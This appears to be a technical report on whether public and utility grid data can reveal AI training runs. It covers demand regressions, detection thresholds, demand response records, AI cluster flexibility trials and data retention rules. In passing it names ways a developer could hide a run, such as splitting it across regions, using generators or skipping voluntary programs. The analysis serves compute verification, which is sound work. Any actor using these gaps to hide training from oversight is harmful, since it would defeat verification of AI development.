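Hourly data still shows slower changes in demand. If the chips were idle beforehand, demand rises when a training run starts and falls when it ends, and in between the run adds about as much at 4 a.m. as at 4 p.m. A sudden loss of load can also appear if it lasts long enough. But a run that starts as another ends, or that takes over chips that were serving users, may cause no step in demand.

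A flat demand profile is weak evidence of a training run. Grid Status' *West Texas and Northern Virginia, Harbingers of Load Growth* shows that demand in far west Texas was already nearly flat around the clock because of oil and gas extraction. By the end of 2024, grid batteries there had added several hundred megawatts of midday charging on average, more than many training sites use.

### A model of ordinary demand

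To look for a step, an analyst first has to predict what demand would have been without it. A simple regression is

$$y_t=\beta_0+\beta_1H_t+\beta_2C_t+\gamma_{w(t)}+g\,t+\Delta\,s_t+\varepsilon_t$$

The region's demand in hour $t$ is $y_t$. $H_t$ and $C_t$ are how many degrees the temperature is below or above a mild level such as 65°F, $\gamma_{w(t)}$ is the usual adjustment for that hour of the week, and $g$ is the growth per hour. The variable $s_t$ is 0 before the suspected start of the run and 1 afterward, so $\Delta$ is the step in megawatts. The residual $\varepsilon_t$ contains everything else, including other customers' unpredictable behavior.

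ERCOT's forecasters use the same kind of model. The *2025 LTLF Report* (2025) describes linear regressions on weather, calendar variables and customer numbers for each of eight weather zones.

Demand in neighboring regions also helps predict a region's demand, because a heat wave or holiday usually affects them all. Ruggles and colleagues filled gaps in EIA-930 using neighboring demand, the season, and demand in the hours just before and after each gap. When they hid good values and predicted them, the mean error was 3.5%, ranging from 1.3% to 11% across balancing authorities. A search for a step in demand would probably have larger errors than theirs, because it has to leave out the adjacent hours. Those hours rise with the step, so a model that used them would predict the higher demand as normal.

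### How large the step has to be

The Dominion zone was drawing 17,448 MW just before the load loss of July 2026, according to Wharton. A model that predicts the zone's demand with a mean error of 3.5% would be off by 611 MW on average. If the errors follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation $\sigma$ is about a quarter larger, 765 MW. In any single hour, a 100 MW step is then 0.13$\sigma$ and a 1,000 MW step is 1.3$\sigma$.

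Averaging helps. If the analyst compares the mean residual over $n$ hours before the start with the mean over $n$ hours after it, and the errors are independent, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2/n}}$$

If the alarm threshold is $z=3$, noise alone triggers it in about one test in 740. A real step with an expected $z$ of 4 triggers it 84% of the time. Reaching that expected $z$ requires $n=32(\sigma/\Delta)^2$ hours of data on each side of the step, which is 1,875 hours for the 100 MW run and 19 hours for the 1,000 MW run.

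Those answers are far too optimistic because the errors are not independent. If the model underestimates air conditioning during a humid week, it is wrong in the same direction for days, and another hour of data adds little. When each hour's error has a correlation $\rho$ with the previous hour's and the link fades steadily, $n$ hours are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. At $\rho=0.95$, an assumed but plausible value, 39 hours of data are worth one.

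Load growth makes a training run harder to detect. FactSet, a financial data company, found that Dominion's load rose 8.4% in a year. At that rate, a zone drawing 17,448 MW adds about 4 MW a day, or as much as the 100 MW run every 25 days. Estimating this trend and the run's step in demand from the same data doubles the uncertainty of the step and quadruples the time required.

| | 100 MW run | 1,000 MW run |
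|---|---|---|
| Share of the zone's load | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| Data needed on each side, independent errors | 78 days | 19 hours |
| With correlated errors | 8.3 years | 30 days |
| With correlated errors and unknown growth | 33 years | 4 months |

This test can't detect the 100 MW run, because the run would have to last for years and no training run does. It can detect the 1,000 MW run if the run continues for months and nothing else of similar size opens or closes nearby.

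A load that starts abruptly is easier to detect, because correlated errors change little from one hour to the next. The new error in each hour has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, or 239 MW. A 1,000 MW load that switches on exactly at the hour is 4.2 times that. If it switches on at half past, the rise is split between two hourly changes of 500 MW, each about twice the usual error. A 100 MW load is too small to detect in either case.

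Searching for jumps also means running many more tests. If an analyst checks every hour of the year for an upward jump of four standard deviations, normally distributed noise produces about one false alarm every three and a half years in each authority's area, or about 17 a year across 63 authorities. Storms, reporting mistakes and factories starting up would add more false alarms.

### The Virginia losses as a check

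Some changes in the load of Northern Virginia's data centers have a known size and time. On July 22, 2026, the Dominion zone lost 3,869 MW of load at about 7:56 a.m., and customers had returned it within 30 minutes. The drop would look much smaller in an hourly average. The loss would lower the average for 8 to 9 a.m. by about 750 MW if the load came back evenly over the half hour, or by about 1,700 MW if it all came back at the end.

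The first three and a half minutes of the loss fall in the previous hour and lower that hour's average by about 220 MW. The change between the two hourly figures is therefore 540 to 1,480 MW, or 2.3 to 6.2 times the hour-to-hour error in the example. In the hourly data, the largest load transfer in PJM's history could look like an ordinary forecasting error.

The July 2024 loss was less than half as large, but about 1,260 MW stayed off the grid for hours. That should lower the hourly figures by 5.3 times the same error, so the smaller event may well be easier to see. These are calculations from the published event reports, not readings from the EIA-930 files. The 2026 loss would be obvious in PJM's five-minute feed.

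Cleaning the data could erase such an event. One of the filters Ruggles and colleagues use removes single-hour spikes and dips, on the reasonable assumption that most are mistakes. Anyone looking for data-center losses should keep the original values as well.

Neither loss shows that the method can find a single site. The largest individual loss in 2024 was 85 MW, about a third of the hour-to-hour error.

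### Easy and hard places to look

A data center is easier to detect when it is the one giant customer of a small balancing authority. Suppose a 100 MW data center opens in an authority that averages 500 MW. Even with an 11% mean error, the worst that Ruggles and colleagues found, detecting it would take 25 days of data on each side of the opening, instead of 8.3 years, under the earlier calculation with correlated errors. With a 5% error, it would take five days.

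Small authorities also have the poorest data. Most of the missing hours that Ruggles and colleagues found came from small and mid-sized authorities. They excluded two of the smallest, including one where more than 16% of the values repeated the previous hour's, sometimes for hundreds of hours. Repeated values like these could easily be mistaken for the plateau of a training run.

Northern Virginia is close to the worst place to look for a training run in public hourly demand data. Dominion told PJM in a letter (Blackwell, 2026) that its data centers reached a combined peak of 4 GW in 2025. A new 100 MW run is 2.5% of that peak, and other data halls are opening all the time. EIA's *Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers* (2026) also lists electric vehicles and electric heating in buildings as sources of growth.

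Even the official figures for the zone differ by more than 100 MW. EIA gives a winter 2025–26 peak of 25,413 MW, but the highest winter value in Dominion's list of record peaks, included in Wharton's slides, is 25,168 MW.

More efficient chips will shrink the step in demand for a given amount of computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts 100,000 H100 accelerators at about 130 MW and cites performance per watt improving by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, chips two years newer could do the same work with about 51 MW. A developer could also divide a run among several regions, so that each region's demand rises by only part of the total.

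### OpenAI's campus in Abilene

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is a good test because its location and purpose are public. OpenAI announced in July 2025 that it had recently begun early training and inference work there. The work ran on Nvidia systems that Oracle had started delivering in June.

ERCOT publishes load distribution factors, the shares it uses to divide demand among points in its grid model, and they are much more detailed than its zone totals. FactSet's *ERCOT Prices Remain Steady Despite Record Load* (2026) reports that the highest hourly loads at two substations next to the campus together rose by about 400 MW in 2026. That is less than 0.5% of a statewide load of 85,000 MW, so the rise would be hard to find in the ERCOT total. It would be easier to see in the total for the weather zone around Abilene, and it is plain at the substations.

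The substation figures are consistent with a campus that kept expanding after its first machines began running. They can't be used to date the first training run, which was under way by July 2025, before the year in which FactSet measured the increase. A yearly maximum also can't show whether the load rose in one step or hall by hall. The substations may serve other customers, and their figures would exclude power from generators on the campus.

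FactSet already knew where to look. The same data show increases from a liquefied natural gas plant at Corpus Christi and a steel mill at Sinton, so a search of every substation in Texas would produce a list of large new loads, including data centers, and someone would then have to identify each one.

### Published searches

Several analysts have found data-center growth in public demand data, but only for whole regions. *Virginia Data Centers* (2024) compared Dominion's demand with that of four nearby regions over five years. Dominion's demand grew by an average of 3.9% a year, while the others ranged from a 1.0% decline to 0.5% growth. The standard deviations of those growth rates were 5.3% to 7.8%, so a single year's increase would be weak evidence of data-center growth.

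FactSet's comparison includes a simple correction for weather. Dominion's 8.4% increase came in a year when temperatures averaged 1.8°F lower, so air conditioning is an unlikely cause. EIA found that 47 of the zone's 50 highest hourly loads between 2019 and 2025 occurred in the last two years. Both analyses rely on other evidence that Virginia has many data centers, because any large, steady new load could produce the same demand data.

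None of these analyses identifies a training run, and no one appears to have published one that does. The detectors researchers have built for training use much more frequent measurements, taken at the facility or closer to the chips.

Searches for other kinds of hidden loads have been more successful, but they used data that the public cannot download. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* describes how the Canadian utility BC Hydro dealt with cannabis growers who were stealing about 850 GWh a year. The theft averaged 97 MW in total, almost the same as the 100 MW run, but was spread over some 4,000 sites. BC Hydro found the growers by checking the energy balance at about 9,000 devices on its feeders, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Sacramento's utility flagged customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW and gave the lists to the police.

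The same paper calculates that a hidden group of 16 H100 accelerators would draw about 26 kilowatts, including cooling. At a substation meter carrying about 1 megawatt, ordinary daytime changes of 30 to 53 kilowatts would mask it, but at night the increase in load when it started would be seven to eight times the background noise. In the Dominion zone's hourly total, 26 kilowatts is smaller than the rounding error.

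In a 2026 letter published by Senator Warren's office, US senators asked EIA to require annual reports from data centers and other large loads, including their hourly energy use and how much of it goes to AI servers. The reports would fill much of this gap if EIA required them and published the figures. ERCOT now publishes a total for all the large loads it has approved.

### Adding satellite images and company statements

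Other public sources can help an analyst decide where and when to look. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes an open database of large AI sites, compiled from satellite images, permits and other public documents. The database gives construction timelines and estimates of each site's power and computing capacity. An analyst can use the power estimate as the expected size of the step in demand and the completion date as its expected time.

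Testing one date instead of a whole year allows a lower alarm threshold. At $z=2$ instead of 3, a single test has a 2.3% chance of a false alarm, and the same 84% detection rate requires 44% less data. For the 1,000 MW run with correlated errors, this reduces the data needed from 30 days on each side of the date to 17.

Capacity can be a poor guide to power use, however. ERCOT's *Monthly Operational Overview June 2026* (2026) reports that large loads approved to draw 8,926 MW reached only 3,966 MW, even when each site's peak for the month is counted regardless of when it occurred. Satellite analysis also involves judgment that outsiders cannot easily check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI has published its method but not detailed instructions for reading the images.

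Demand data can then show whether power use rose when the building appeared to be ready. In a favorable region, an increase could expose a site that its owner had described as unfinished or idle. Evidence that the site is training a model would still have to come from the company's own statement or an inspection.

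## Demand response programs as a source of operating data

Some data centers join demand response programs, in which they agree to use less electricity when the grid is short of it. These programs record each site's electricity use separately, which public hourly data rarely do. Unlike with ordinary metering, someone outside the site chooses when the load should change, then checks whether it did.

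A customer who only buys electricity needs a meter. A customer who sells a reduction also needs a way to prove how much it would have used otherwise, so the programs keep more records:

| Record | What it contains | What it could show about a data center |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | How much the site can cut, and how quickly | How much load its owner considers flexible |
| Baseline | An estimate of what the site would have drawn | How regular its load is |
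| Telemetry | Live power readings | The speed and shape of the response |
| Dispatch instruction | The time, size and length of the requested cut | Whether a change in load had an outside cause |
| Measured response | The baseline minus the metered load | How deep the cut was and how long it lasted |
| Settlement | The payment or penalty | Whether the site delivered what it had promised |

### Controllable loads in Texas

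ERCOT's most demanding category is the controllable load resource, which must be able to raise or lower its consumption under ERCOT's direct control. Butler (2026) explains in *ERCOT Operations* that such a load must qualify for dispatch by the same software that dispatches power plants. ERCOT (2023) requires telemetry every two seconds. That is still too slow to measure the frequency of a 0.4 Hz training rhythm, but it could just capture the 0.2 Hz rhythm that was most common at the Virginia training site.

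The telemetry covers more than current power draw. ERCOT's (2024) list for groups of small loads includes the lowest and highest power at which the load can run, its status and its current instruction. If a 100 MW data center reports a minimum of 70 MW, its operator believes it can cut 30 MW. If that minimum later rises to 95 MW while the load stays at 100 MW, an urgent job may have replaced work that could wait.

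A site follows a dispatch by moving its load to the level ERCOT sends. ERCOT's *Performance Monitoring* (2022) scores controllable loads under the same heading as generators and batteries. If the instruction is 80 MW and the site averages 83 MW, it misses by 3 MW, or 3.75%. Texas regulators approved ERCOT's *Implement Nodal Dispatch and Energy Settlement for Controllable Load Resources* (2023) in November 2024. Under this rule change, each large controllable load gets instructions and prices for its own point on the grid instead of its zone.

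According to a consultants' report included in Collins (2026), *Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response*, only six controllable loads, totaling 252 MW, qualified for ERCOT's main fast reserve in 2025. Another 340 loads, totaling 7,568 MW, qualified as non-controllable. These drop in large blocks, either on instruction or when a relay detects low grid frequency, so their records provide little evidence of how finely a site can adjust its work.

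A rule in ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) may bring more data centers into demand response by creating a provisional type of controllable load for sites waiting for new transmission lines. According to an unofficial guide, LLI Radar's *PGRR145 / NPRR1325 · the batch study process*, such a site gets firm power up to a limit and can draw more before the lines are built if it lets ERCOT curtail the excess. A developer that needs power quickly would then have a strong reason to accept ERCOT's control.

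### Summer peaks and Senate Bill 6

The strongest incentive to cut load in Texas is a transmission charge. A large customer's charge for the year depends on its demand during four 15-minute intervals of the previous year, when system demand peaked in June, July, August and September. At the 2025 rate of $68.55 per kilowatt, a site that used 25 MW less in all four intervals would save about $1.7 million.

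Nobody knows in advance which intervals will count toward the charge, so customers cut their load on many hot afternoons. Collins's consultants list 24 days in summer 2024 with reductions of at least 2,500 MW between 4 and 5 p.m., the largest being 4,949 MW. Because no dispatch instruction accompanies these cuts, an analyst with a site's interval readings would have to compare its load on hot and mild afternoons, with up to two dozen comparisons in a summer. Texas regulators are reviewing the charge, so the pattern could change.

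Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, adds a paid curtailment service for customers of at least 75 MW. Participants would get at least 24 hours' notice and stay curtailed until the emergency ends. The law excludes customers who already respond to wholesale prices or take part in another reliability service. Law360's *How New Law Transforms Large-Load Power Projects in Texas* explains that utilities must also write protocols for mandatory curtailment of new large customers when the grid has to shed load.

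ERCOT is building software to send curtailment instructions to these sites. Butler describes a first version for large loads that share a connection with a generator and a later one for sites whose backup generators can cover at least half their load. These requirements would produce a dated instruction and a response even for data centers that never volunteered for demand response.

### PJM's calls of July 2 and 3, 2026

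PJM pays customers in advance to be ready to cut load. Baker (2026), in *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3*, divides them into two groups. "Emergency" resources are generators on the customer's side of the meter whose permits allow them to run only in a declared emergency. Everything else is "pre-emergency". PJM called on both groups on both days of a record heat wave. PJM's *Estimated Demand Response Activity* (2026) gives the times by zone, and these are the calls for July 2:

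| Resource | Notified | Reduction due | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emergency, two hours' notice | 11:30 a.m. | 1:30 p.m. | 9:30 p.m. |
| Pre-emergency, one hour's notice | 12:30 p.m. | 1:30 p.m. | 9:30 p.m. |
| Pre-emergency, 30 minutes' notice, eastern zones and Dominion | 3:45 p.m. | 4:15 p.m. | 9:30 p.m. |
| Pre-emergency, 30 minutes' notice, western zones | 4:45 p.m. | 5:15 p.m. | 9:30 p.m. |
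| Emergency generators | 5:00 p.m. | 5:30, 6:00 or 7:00 p.m., depending on notice | 9:00 p.m. |

Customers in the first two rows had to hold their reduction for eight hours. A data center that did so either had work that could wait that long or had another source of power. The notice period it signed up for also indicates how quickly it can respond.

The total response is uncertain. *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors* (Hanson, 2026) gives preliminary demand response "performance" of about 6,113 MW on July 2. Baker's slides give the same figure as the reduction that the customers' representatives expected to deliver, and 5,037 MW as the expected reduction for July 3. Calculating the actual reductions requires meter data. PJM wanted this data by August 31 and September 1 for payments, and by September 14, more than ten weeks after the events,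 for checking compliance.

Demand response also complicates the search for training runs in public data. Micek (2026) reports that PJM's record peak of 168,158 MW includes an estimate of the load that customers cut. The highest instantaneous load PJM measured that day was 162,713 MW. An analyst who mixed the two kinds of figure could introduce a false step of more than 5,000 MW into the load data, several times the size of the largest training run considered earlier.

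### How a baseline works, and how training upsets it

A common type of baseline averages a site's load at the same time on several recent days, then adjusts for how the current day started:

$$B_t=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}L_{d,t}+a,\qquad R_t=B_t-L_t$$

Here $L_{d,t}$ is the load at time $t$ on earlier day $d$, and $L_t$ is the metered load during the event. The adjustment $a$ is how far the site's load was above or below its usual level in the hours before the notice. The credited reduction is $R_t$.

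Suppose a data center drew 98, 101, 100, 99 and 102 MW between 4 and 5 p.m. on the last five weekdays, an average of 100 MW. On the day of a demand response event, it was running 4 MW above its usual load before the notice arrived, so its baseline is 104 MW. If the meter shows 79 MW during the event, the site gets credit for 25 MW, or 75 MWh over three hours.

This works for a factory or office building whose load is similar from day to day. A training site's load depends on when runs start and stop, which can be unrelated to the time of day. The next table is for a hypothetical site that draws 100 MW when it is training and 60 MW when it is not.

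| What happens | Baseline (MW) | Metered (MW) | Credited cut (MW) | Real cut (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A long run slows down on request | 100 | 75 | 25 | 25 |
| A run happens to end as the event starts | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| The site postpones a run due to start during the event | 60 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| The site moves 10 MW of extra work into the hours before the notice, then slows down | 110 | 75 | 35 | 25 |
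| A run that began two days ago slows down; no adjustment | 76 | 75 | 1 | 25 |

The metered load is therefore more useful than the credited reduction for studying the site. The second row is especially easy to misread, because a run that ended on its own would be recorded as a successful response.

ERCOT's emergency service pays loads to be ready to cut within 10 or 30 minutes. A site with a "drop-to" arrangement only has to bring its load down to an agreed level. Enel's *Program Season*, a guide for participants, explains that any customer may choose this method, but that ERCOT examines a customer's load pattern before allowing a "drop-by" baseline. Approval for drop-by is therefore some evidence that a site's load is predictable. A drop-to record proves less about flexibility, because a site with a 60 MW limit complies without doing anything if its computing run has already finished and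 its load is below that limit.

### Trials on AI clusters

The first field trial on a commercial AI cluster took place in Phoenix in May 2025. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which used 256 Nvidia A100 accelerators in an Oracle data center, controlled by software from the startup Emerald AI. On May 1 and May 3, when local demand peaked, the cluster cut its power by 25% for three hours, with a 15-minute ramp at each end. *Nature Energy* published the work in 2026.

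The software could limit each accelerator's power, pause jobs or give them fewer accelerators. It sorted jobs into four tiers by how much slowing their users would accept over three to six hours: none, 10%, 25% or 50%. In 33 experiments with 212 jobs, no job slowed more than its tier allowed. Pre-training was more sensitive to moderate power limits than fine-tuning or inference.

Because of these tiers, the depth of a power cut is a poor guide to the workloads behind it. In one of the trial's mixes, 14 of 32 servers ran training that could slow by half, four ran fine-tuning that could slow by a quarter, and 14 ran inference that could not slow at all. If power falls in proportion to speed, that mix can cut its power by exactly 25%. A mix with about 80% training could cut 36%. Both mixes could have met the utility's request and produced the same power record.

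The accelerators in Phoenix would draw about 102 kilowatts at their rated 400 watts each, so the cut was at most about 26 kilowatts. The team measured the cut at the accelerators, so a utility's meter would probably show a smaller percentage reduction.

A London trial in December 2025 was about the same size but tested faster responses. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 130-kilowatt cluster of 96 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra accelerators that received 22 dispatch events over five days, some without warning. The cluster cut power by 30% within 40 seconds and by 40% in about a minute. Other cuts of 10% to 40% lasted from two to ten hours. The software met all of its more than 200 targets, even though it worked without a schedule of when jobs would start or finish.

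*Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), a white paper by the partners Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, reports that the highest-priority jobs kept 98.8% of their normal performance during a long reduction. Williams and colleagues call the conditions "production", but EPRI's *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)* states that the operator took the cluster out of production for the tests. The jobs were realistic examples rather than customers' work with deadlines. Emerald AI also sells the software, so a trial by a utility on paying customers' jobs would be stronger evidence.

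That evidence may come from Aurora, a 96 MW data center in Manassas, Virginia. S&P Global (2025) reports that Nvidia, Emerald AI, PJM and others announced it in October 2025 as a model for flexible AI sites. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, planned to test nearly 100 MW there in late 2026. No one appears to have published results yet. The test would be more than 700 times as large as the London test and large enough for a utility to follow in its own SCADA data.

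### What a response reveals

A series of demand responses can show how much of a site's load is flexible, how fast it changes, how long the operator will keep it reduced and whether it rebounds afterward. It seldom shows which computing jobs were cut back. In London, the grid companies sent a target, a duration and ramp times. The job priorities stayed inside Emerald AI's software, along with the "power signatures" it had learned for different kinds of job. An inspector who wanted to identify job classes would need the software's logs from the data center or its software supplier.

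Inference workloads can also take part in demand response. Williams and colleagues limited the power of 80 accelerators running inference in Ashburn, Virginia, for three hours, while a similar cluster in Chicago took over some of the requests. Users in Ashburn waited about 30 milliseconds longer for a reply to begin. *Creating Power Flexibility in Datacenters via Query Routing* (2026) simulated 10,000 H100 accelerators running only inference. Sending queries to different models reduced power by up to 16%, and the simulated fleet reached 90% of a requested change in about ten seconds.

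Phasor data recorded during a dispatch would reveal more about how a site cut its load. Suppose a site with a 0.4 Hz rhythm receives an order to cut 25 MW. If it limits the power of its main run and the run slows by 10%, the rhythm should fall to 0.36 Hz. If it runs a generator at a steady 25 MW alongside the grid supply, the average load falls but the rhythm stays at 0.4 Hz. Pausing unrelated jobs would also leave the rhythm unchanged, so this test could confirm that the main run slowed but not that a generator was running. None of the published trials tested this.

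Participants commonly respond by running generators. ERCOT's emergency service accepts generators, and PJM's emergency category consists of them. On the evening of July 2, 2026, PJM warned large customers in three zones, including Dominion's, to be ready to move to backup generators within 15 minutes. PJM never gave the order, but if it had, data centers could have left the grid without pausing any jobs, as they did by accident three weeks later.

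### Who takes part

Sites that volunteer for demand response are not typical of AI data centers. Cryptocurrency mines made up 64% of the capacity ERCOT bought for its emergency service for the winter of 2025–26. Mines often cut their load before ERCOT tells them to. When ERCOT last used the service, on September 6, 2023, 60% of the participating resources had already cut their load. A mine's record may therefore show its response to prices more than its response to ERCOT's instruction.

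The economics help explain the mix. Collins's consultants report that the most price-sensitive loads in Texas switch off at about $70 per MWh. On the earlier H100 assumptions, one MWh runs about 595 accelerators for an hour. At an assumed $2 per accelerator-hour, pausing them costs about $1,190, so a training site would not stop for ordinary price spikes, but it might stop to avoid the summer transmission charge. Cutting 1 MW for an hour on each of 24 afternoons would cost about $29,000 in lost computing and could save $68,550. If the site had to pause for three hours each time to be sure of catching the peak, the cost would rise to about $86,000, more than the savings.

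A developer with an urgent or secret training run could stay out of the voluntary programs. Its absence would prove little, because many ordinary data centers stay out too. Compulsory curtailment under Senate Bill 6 would apply to some of these sites, but only in Texas and only during grid emergencies. In a mild year, there might be no curtailment events to record.

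## Who holds the records and for how long

Several companies hold a data center's meter readings, telemetry and waveforms, and each deletes or condenses them on its own schedule. The measurements with the highest sampling rates reveal the most about a training run, but they take up the most storage and are usually discarded first. Whether an investigator can study a run months later depends largely on what the utility chose to keep.

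### From the instrument to the archive

The meter stores billing readings in its own memory, which may hold only about 45 days of them. The utility collects the readings and sends them on for settlement, sometimes only as a total for many customers. Utilities have financial reasons to keep their own copies. In Texas, for example, a large customer's transmission charge depends on readings from four intervals in the previous summer.

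Federal rules in 18 CFR Part 125 set minimum retention periods for utility records by type, and state billing rules can add to them. However, a utility that must keep its bills does not necessarily have to keep every interval reading used to calculate them.

A database called a historian stores SCADA readings, often in compressed form. Utilities use this history to investigate outages and estimate missing billing data.

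The energy management system also saves some of its state-estimator cases, which are snapshots of the grid model fitted to the readings. Each case contains one fitted load per site, and a false reading can make that load wrong, as in the earlier three-bus example. An investigator would need the original readings and their quality flags to find the error.

Phasor data usually go into the transmission owner's archive, and the RTO may receive a live copy. Waveform files often stay on the recorder until an engineer retrieves them after a fault. Demand response records are in several places because the grid operator has the dispatch instruction and the customer or its representative submits the meter data.

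| Record | Creator | Copies | Usual resolution after archiving | Required or usual retention | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing intervals | Utility or metering company | Customer, supplier, sometimes the RTO | 5 to 60 minutes, unchanged | Federal and state rules vary by record; utilities often need them for later charges | Customer and the companies that bill it |
| SCADA history | Utility | RTO | A few seconds, or averages over minutes or hours | Company practice | Utility and RTO staff |
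| State-estimator cases | Utility or RTO | Grid planners | One solution every few minutes | Company practice | Grid operators and planners |
| Phasor archive | Transmission owner | RTO | 30 or 60 reports a second, sometimes only averages | 10 days where NERC's standard applies; more than a year at Dominion | Transmission owner, RTO, NERC on request |
| Waveform files | Owner of the recorder | NERC or the RTO on request | Full detail, for half a second to a few minutes | 10 days where NERC's standard applies; longer if engineers save the file | Same as for phasors |
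| Demand response records | Customer's representative and RTO | Utility | Billing intervals for the event and the baseline days | At least until payment and compliance checks end | Parties to the program |

In PJM, the last group of records must be kept for at least ten weeks, judging by the deadline for compliance data after the July 2026 calls.

### Ten days of measurements, three years of evidence

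The main legal minimum for fast measurements in North America comes from NERC's *PRC-002-4*, a standard for recording disturbances on the high-voltage grid. NERC's May 2026 alert cites a later version, PRC-002-5, which may have different terms. The 2023 version covers three kinds of record:

| Record | What it contains | Minimum detail |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence of events | When each circuit breaker opened or closed | Clock within 2 milliseconds of standard time |
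| Fault recording | Voltage and current waveforms around a fault | 16 samples a cycle, normally for half a second |
| Dynamic disturbance recording | Voltage, current, power and frequency | 30 reports a second, calculated from at least 960 samples a second |

A half-second fault recording would capture only a fifth of one 2.5-second training iteration. The dynamic record is much more useful because newer equipment must store it continuously and at a high enough rate to follow the iterations.

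The standard does not require a dynamic recorder at a data center solely because of the center's size. It covers large generators, certain direct-current lines and equipment tied to stability limits, plus enough other equipment to provide at least one monitored point for every 3,000 MW of peak demand. For PJM, with a record peak of 168,158 MW, that minimum is about 56 points across its whole area.

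Older recorders can miss even large events. If the equipment predates July 2016 and cannot record continuously, the owner may save three-minute records when a trigger operates. In the Eastern Interconnection, the owner can satisfy the rule with any one of these triggers:

- a frequency below 59.75 Hz or above 61 Hz;
- a frequency that falls faster than about 0.03 Hz per second or rises faster than 0.125 Hz per second;
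- a voltage below a set level, no lower than 85% of normal, for five seconds.

An old recorder with only these triggers might have saved nothing from the Virginia loss of July 2026, because the frequency rose at perhaps 0.06 Hz per second to a peak of 60.092 Hz, and the initial fault lasted no more than 50 milliseconds.

The standard requires owners to keep the measurements retrievable for ten calendar days, including the day of recording. If someone entitled to the data requests them within that time, the owner has 30 days to supply them.

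The same document also sets retention periods for compliance evidence, which shows that the owner followed the rules. The owner must keep most evidence about its recorders for three years, and evidence about which locations need recorders for five. These periods are easy to mistake for how long the data itself must be kept. Station drawings, device settings or a dated message that accompanied a data file can serve as evidence.

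Two years after a training run, an auditor could therefore confirm that a recorder had the correct settings throughout the run, even if nobody still had any of the recorder's measurements. Recordings also count as evidence, so a utility might have saved a few for an audit, but these would probably be samples of faults rather than a continuous record of one customer.

NERC's newer standard for wind, solar and battery plants, *PRC-028-1*, requires fault recordings of each phase's voltage and current, along with active and reactive power. According to the *IBR Compliance Roadmap*, a guide from the compliance company Certrec, plant owners must keep the data retrievable for 20 days and supply them within 15 days of a request. They must keep compliance evidence for three years. NERC has used this standard as a model for its data-center rules.

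Grid operators can have their own retention rules. For example, ERCOT's operating guide has a separate section on keeping fault recordings and breaker records (ERCOT, 2026).

These minimums are short compared with what storage would allow. A six-channel phasor record at 30 reports a second takes up about 45 GB a year, so a utility could keep one site's data for decades on an ordinary disk. Continuous waveforms from a whole grid would take far more space, about 1,400 TB a year at the rate of Dominion's 66-substation pilot.

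### What compression destroys

Lossless compression lets software restore every original reading. Data historians and long-term archives often save more space by discarding detail, which no one can recover from the compressed copy.

One archiving method stores a new reading only when it differs from the last stored one by more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 1 MW, the archive keeps a 12 MW swing but records a 0.8 MW swing as a flat line. If a data center smooths its load with batteries, the utility's archive could therefore lose the regular swings that remain, even though the original telemetry contained them.

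Another method, downsampling, reduces the number of readings. Keeping one phasor report every five seconds would flatten a steady 0.4 Hz swing, just as a five-second SCADA scan does. Averaging all the readings in each interval is usually safer, but it weakens fast oscillations. The fraction of an oscillation's size that remains is

$$A=\left|\frac{\sin(\pi fT)}{\pi fT}\right|$$

where $f$ is the oscillation's frequency and $T$ is the length of the averaging interval. If the archive stores one average per interval, the half-rate limit also applies, so an oscillation faster than $1/(2T)$ appears at a false frequency.

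The table applies this to the three patterns that Dominion's engineers found at the Virginia training site. Each cell gives the fraction that remains and the frequency at which it appears.

| Averaging interval | 0.2 Hz pattern | 0.4 Hz pattern | 0.7 Hz pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a second | 98%, at 0.2 Hz | 94%, at 0.4 Hz | 81%, at 0.7 Hz |
| One second | 94%, at 0.2 Hz | 76%, at 0.4 Hz | 37%, at 0.3 Hz |
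| Two seconds | 76%, at 0.2 Hz | 23%, at 0.1 Hz | 22%, at 0.2 Hz |
| One minute | None | None | None |

The two-second archive is the most misleading because it would show the site's 0.7 Hz pattern at 0.2 Hz, the frequency of another pattern there. An analyst with only that archive might conclude that the site had behaved the same way all year. An analyst using the one-second archive could recover the true size of the 0.4 Hz swing by dividing by 0.76, but would first have to know that 0.4 Hz was its true frequency.

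Averaging also hides brief disturbances. If the voltage falls to 0.25 per unit for 42 milliseconds, the one-second average is about 0.97 per unit, which looks like a minor dip, and the one-minute average is 0.9995. Storing each interval's minimum and maximum would take little extra space and would preserve the depth of the dip and the 12 MW range of a training load, but not the timing within the interval.

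### A long record that survived

A utility can choose to keep phasor data in several resolutions at once, as Dominion does in its PredictiveGrid database. Mishra and colleagues could therefore search about a year of coarse data for patterns and use finer data for shorter periods.

Long data retention made the year-long study possible, even though no one had planned in advance to watch for training. A utility that kept only ten days of data could have deleted the last trace of the site's 0.7 Hz pattern by mid-September 2024, long before the July 2025 line outage led Dominion's engineers to investigate.

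Studying a ripple above 15 Hz would require the archive to include waveforms as well as the 30-per-second phasors. Averages suited to finding the slow rhythm would also be poorly suited to studying how fast a site disconnected during a fault.

### New rules in 2026

NERC addressed the lack of recorders at data centers in its Level 3 alert of May 4, 2026. In the sixth "essential action", NERC advises transmission owners to install devices that record continuously at a lower resolution and save higher-resolution data when triggered. Transmission owners can also arrange access to recorders the data center already has. NERC wants them to share the data with planners, grid operators and its own investigators after a disturbance.

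Companies had to tell NERC whether they already had such recorders or planned to get them, and one possible answer was "Beyond 2028". They face no penalty for not installing them. The alert also sets no common retention period, leaving the sampling rate, triggers and storage time to be chosen for each facility.

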